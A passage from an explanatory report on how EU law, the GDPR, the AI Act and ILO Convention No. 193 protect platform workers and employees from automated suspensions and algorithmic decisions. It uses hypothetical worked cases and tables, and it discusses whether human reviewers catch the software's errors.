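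Simet and Bacciarelli reported just before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally cannot yet use it against a private company. German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot require a two-week review that no German law provides for.

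The EU can take governments to court if they miss the deadline for putting a directive into national law. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers. Such fines put pressure on finance ministries but do not compensate workers.

Laws that are passed late may also be weak. According to Stawiska, unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, although the directive states that it does not justify reducing protection. In Germany, the upper house of parliament has suggested that delivery platforms should have to employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour. The directive allows intermediaries but requires countries to give people who work through them the same protection as those who work directly for a platform.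 Without clear rules, the platform and the subcontractor could each blame the other for a courier's suspension.

### The global treaty

The ILO adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to GS Times' *ILO Adopts Convention No. 193 on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027.

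Under the ILO text, platforms must tell workers before they start whether automated systems monitor them or generate decisions, and how far this affects their conditions and access to work. Governments must ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly and respect basic labour rights. Workers can request a written explanation when an automated system generates a significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review of unpaid earnings, suspensions and deactivations. Governments must prohibit deactivations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

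The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Anyone whose data a company handles | People who work through platforms in the EU | Platform workers in countries that ratify |
| Which decisions a company must explain | Serious ones that software makes alone | Significant ones that software makes or supports | Significant harmful ones that an automated system generates |
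| What a human must do | Step in when the person asks | Make the decision to suspend or close an account | Have "appropriate" involvement |
| Time to reply | One month, or three in complex cases | Two weeks for a review | No "unreasonable delay" |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Late in most EU countries | Not in force |

The convention requires little compared with the directive. It has no presumption of employment and no fixed deadline, and it provides for reviews only "as appropriate". Its right to an explanation does not clearly cover the price of a job, which many drivers most want to understand, although platforms must give them accurate information about payments and deductions. Governments can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise. They must protect companies' commercially sensitive information, but the convention has no procedure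 like the EU court's for weighing secrecy against a worker's need to know.

A stricter treaty might have attracted fewer ratifications, however. Governments, employers and unions all took part in the negotiations, and even a modest standard could help a driver in a country with no rules. The convention also covers most self-employed workers. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, describes this breadth as important but notes that some provisions let countries adapt protection to employment status. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the adoption a major step, though whether it becomes one depends largely on what ratifying countries decide is "appropriate".

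### A courier locked out after a selfie check

Nadia, a hypothetical self-employed courier in Milan, earns €80 a day, five days a week. On a Monday evening, the app prompts her for a selfie, fails to match it to her profile photo and immediately suspends her account.

The check itself may be lawful. The directive bans comparing a worker's face with a database of many people's faces, but according to its preamble, platforms may still compare it with an earlier photograph of the same person if data protection law allows this. The preamble also describes reliable identity checks as essential, partly because of account renting. The platform cannot simply rely on Nadia's consent, since she could hardly refuse without losing work.

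The automatic suspension is harder to defend. If Italy's law follows the directive, a person should have decided to suspend her before she lost access. The directive makes no exception for short suspensions. The platform could ask for another selfie while leaving the account open, but if it blocks her until she passes, that probably counts as restricting her account.

On Monday evening Nadia should receive written reasons, and she can ask to speak to the contact person. She should ask for the two photographs, the match score and any other ground for the suspension. It is most useful to ask what would have changed the result. She can replace her profile photograph if it is five years old, but a new one may not help if the software often fails to recognise people with dark skin.

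If she requests a review on Tuesday, she should have a written answer within two weeks. The wait will cost her about €800 unless the platform restores her access sooner. The directive entitles her to compensation for damage if the platform infringed her rights, but it doesn't set a daily rate. Washington State does set one for drivers who win their cases. If the platform argues that she is a business user, she may first have to settle whether she is entitled to a review.

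Proving discrimination would be harder, because Nadia would need failure rates for different groups and sees only her own result. The directive requires platforms to assess the effects of their automated decisions, including on equal treatment, at least every two years. But it bars them from inferring workers' ethnic origin. A platform could avoid this conflict by testing the software on photographs from volunteers who have stated their ethnicity for that purpose.

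In Munich, Nadia would have to rely mainly on the GDPR. She could ask for a person to reconsider an automatic suspension, but the company could normally take a month to respond. Once the ILO convention is in force, she could ask for a written explanation and, where appropriate, a review if she worked in a country that had ratified it. The timing would depend on national law.

### An employee disciplined on an algorithm's advice

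Marek, who is also invented, works in a warehouse in the EU. Software ranks him among the slowest tenth of the staff and recommends a written warning. His supervisor glances at the ranking and signs the warning.

The directive does not help Marek, because the warehouse is not a digital labour platform. He can use the GDPR to ask for his scan records, which might show that he spent an hour helping a colleague. But his employer can argue that the rules on automated decisions do not apply because the supervisor made the decision.

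Marek could reply that the signature was symbolic, as in the Uber case. He could also cite the Austrian case, in which one firm calculated the credit score and another refused the contract. If the rules can cover a score that someone else acts on, they might also cover a ranking that almost entirely determines whether he gets a warning. He would still have to show that the warning seriously affected him, which is easier to show for a dismissal.

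The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, may give workers more rights. It classes several uses of AI at work as high-risk and provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of these systems. However, Wolters Kluwer notes that the Act does not give every worker the convention's sequence of explanation, challenge and review. It also covers only AI, so it may not apply to a simple spreadsheet formula that ranks staff.

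The Act's main obligations for these systems, which include risk management, data rules and human oversight, are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act, so it is unclear how far the delay affects it. Other parts already apply, including a requirement since August 2026 to disclose when people are dealing with AI, which should help couriers who cannot tell whether a chat reply came from a person. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

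The next table compares what Nadia and Marek can expect if their countries apply the EU rules in full. National laws and contracts differ, especially for employees.

| | Nadia, self-employed courier | Marek, warehouse employee |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Decision by a human | Required for a suspension | Required only where rules on automated decisions apply |
| Written reasons | By the day the suspension takes effect | Depends on national law and the employer's procedure |
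| Review within two weeks | Yes, unless she is a business user | Depends on national law and the employer's procedure |
| Someone who has seen the work | Unlikely | Usually a supervisor |
| Pay during the dispute | None from this platform | Normally continues after a warning |

Nadia has clearer rights over the algorithm, but Marek is in a better position because he can keep earning while he complains. If Nadia won employee status, she would have both kinds of protection.

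Many employees could be in Marek's position. A Wolters Kluwer article cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, in which 90 per cent of American managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the European countries. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used such tools had at least one concern about whether they could trust them. The article argues that workers need an explanation because software affects their livelihood, not because they work through a platform.

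That is a good argument for giving Marek a right to challenge the ranking, but a weaker one for copying every platform rule into every workplace, as the article accepts. An employer with an experienced supervisor and a working appeals procedure may not need a special contact person for software. But it should have to show that the supervisor could disagree with the ranking.

### Incomplete and unusable data

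The right to data is the oldest of these rights and has produced the most evidence. It made the Oxford audit of Uber drivers' pay possible, but a driver working alone would struggle to match payments with trips as the researchers did.

Companies can obstruct workers' access to their data without refusing it. In a decision dated December 2023, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million over its handling of drivers' privacy. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to see their data, and had failed to specify how long it kept the data and which countries outside Europe received it.

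The directive should make the files easier to use. Platforms must provide free tools for exporting the data that workers generate, including ratings, in a standard machine-readable format. If a worker asks, they must also send the data directly to a third party, such as a union or a rival platform. The files may not include offers that workers refused, which researchers need to test whether an app offers people different pay for the same job.

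Giving workers more data will not always make decisions clearer to them. In the mock-platform experiment, a general notice about the algorithm did little on its own to make people feel better informed. The directive's first-day notice could have the same weakness.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

The evidence from platforms on whether human review works is indirect but not encouraging. The Amsterdam appeal court was not persuaded that Uber's reviews were much more than symbolic, and most drivers who qualified for representation in Washington State got their deactivations overturned. The Minecraft experiment shows that an AI's advice can sway human managers, but it doesn't show how often reviewers approve errors.

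A company's reversal rate can mislead when the company offers it as proof that reviews work. The table shows two invented platforms that each flag 1,000 workers.

| | Platform X | Platform Y |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent workers flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Innocent workers whom reviewers clear | 45 | 100 |
| Cheats whom reviewers clear | 95 | 40 |
| **Share of decisions reversed** | **14%** | **14%** |
| Innocent workers who lose their accounts | 5 | 400 |

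A company with accurate software and reviewers who identify nine in ten innocent workers can report the same reversal rate as a company with bad software and reviewers who identify only one in five. Seattle's data on the outcomes of challenges will be useful, but they will need careful reading because of this.

A regulator could test reviewers by adding cases with known answers to their usual work. Suppose a platform confirms 100 workers' identities in person, then sends their failed selfie checks to reviewers without telling them this. If the reviewers clear 90, the review works fairly well for cases like these, but if they clear only 20, it is mostly a formality. The platform should also include known impostors, because reviewers who clear everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. The directive's two-yearly evaluations would be a good place for such a test, although the directive does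 not require one.

Reviewers also need time and new evidence. Someone who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If that person sees only the same dark selfie and the software's result, the review may add little. A short video call with Nadia would probably resolve the case. The directive requires enough staff with the authority to overrule the software and protects them from punishment for doing so, but it does not set a minimum time per case or require reviewers to contact the worker.

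### The cost of waiting

Rights that depend on regulators can take years to produce a result. The French complaint that led to Uber's €825 million fine began in 2020, according to CNIL, and the decision came in August 2026. The fine may deter other companies, but it does not itself compensate drivers who lost income.

A worker therefore has to weigh the likely gain against the time and cost of a dispute. If Nadia loses two weeks' work, she has €800 at stake, which could easily be less than a lawyer's bill. The directive lets unions and other organisations act for workers, and requires countries to protect workers who complain from retaliation. Courts can make platforms disclose evidence, including confidential information. These rules make a collective case more realistic, but they do not replace Nadia's lost income while she waits for the outcome.

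In low-risk disputes, the platform could leave the worker's account open until the review ends. A late vehicle document or a low rating rarely makes it urgent to stop someone working. Where there is danger, the platform could suspend the worker immediately and pay for the lost time if the suspension turns out to be wrong. Having to pay would give the company a reason to finish the review quickly.

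### What the companies object to

Uber disagrees with the Dutch decision. It told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now have human reviews and a chance to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). If so, legal pressure may have led Uber to change its policies long before the fine, but the timing alone cannot prove it.

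The directive does not prevent platforms from acting quickly on urgent safety complaints. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, a staff member on duty could read the report and suspend the driver within minutes, and someone else could examine the evidence the next day. That second review has to be thorough, because the first person may approve every alert.

Explanations can also help dishonest workers avoid detection. If a platform reveals that it flags anyone who collects more than six cancellation fees a week, some will stop at six. The platform could instead identify the suspicious trips without revealing the threshold. This would let an honest driver explain, for example, that a stadium exit had closed, and would tell cheats less about how to avoid the check. But a driver may sometimes need the threshold to show that the rule itself is unreasonable.

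Cost is a weaker objection, at least for suspensions. In the earlier example of a fraud test that flagged 1,900 workers, careful reviewers cleared 900 innocent ones. If each case takes an hour and staff cost €30 an hour, the reviews cost €57,000. If each cleared worker would otherwise have lost €800, the reviews save workers €720,000. But the company pays for reviews that mainly benefit workers, so it might not employ enough reviewers voluntarily.

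The objection is stronger for everyday decisions. A courier may get 30 offers a day, and the directive's right to an explanation could cover the choice and price of each one. No company could have a trained person explain every offer to every courier. Platforms could show the main reasons in the app and keep staff for disputes about repeated patterns or large sums. Even a short explanation in the app may be difficult for a system such as DiDi's newest dispatch model, because the reasons for its decisions are hard to recover.
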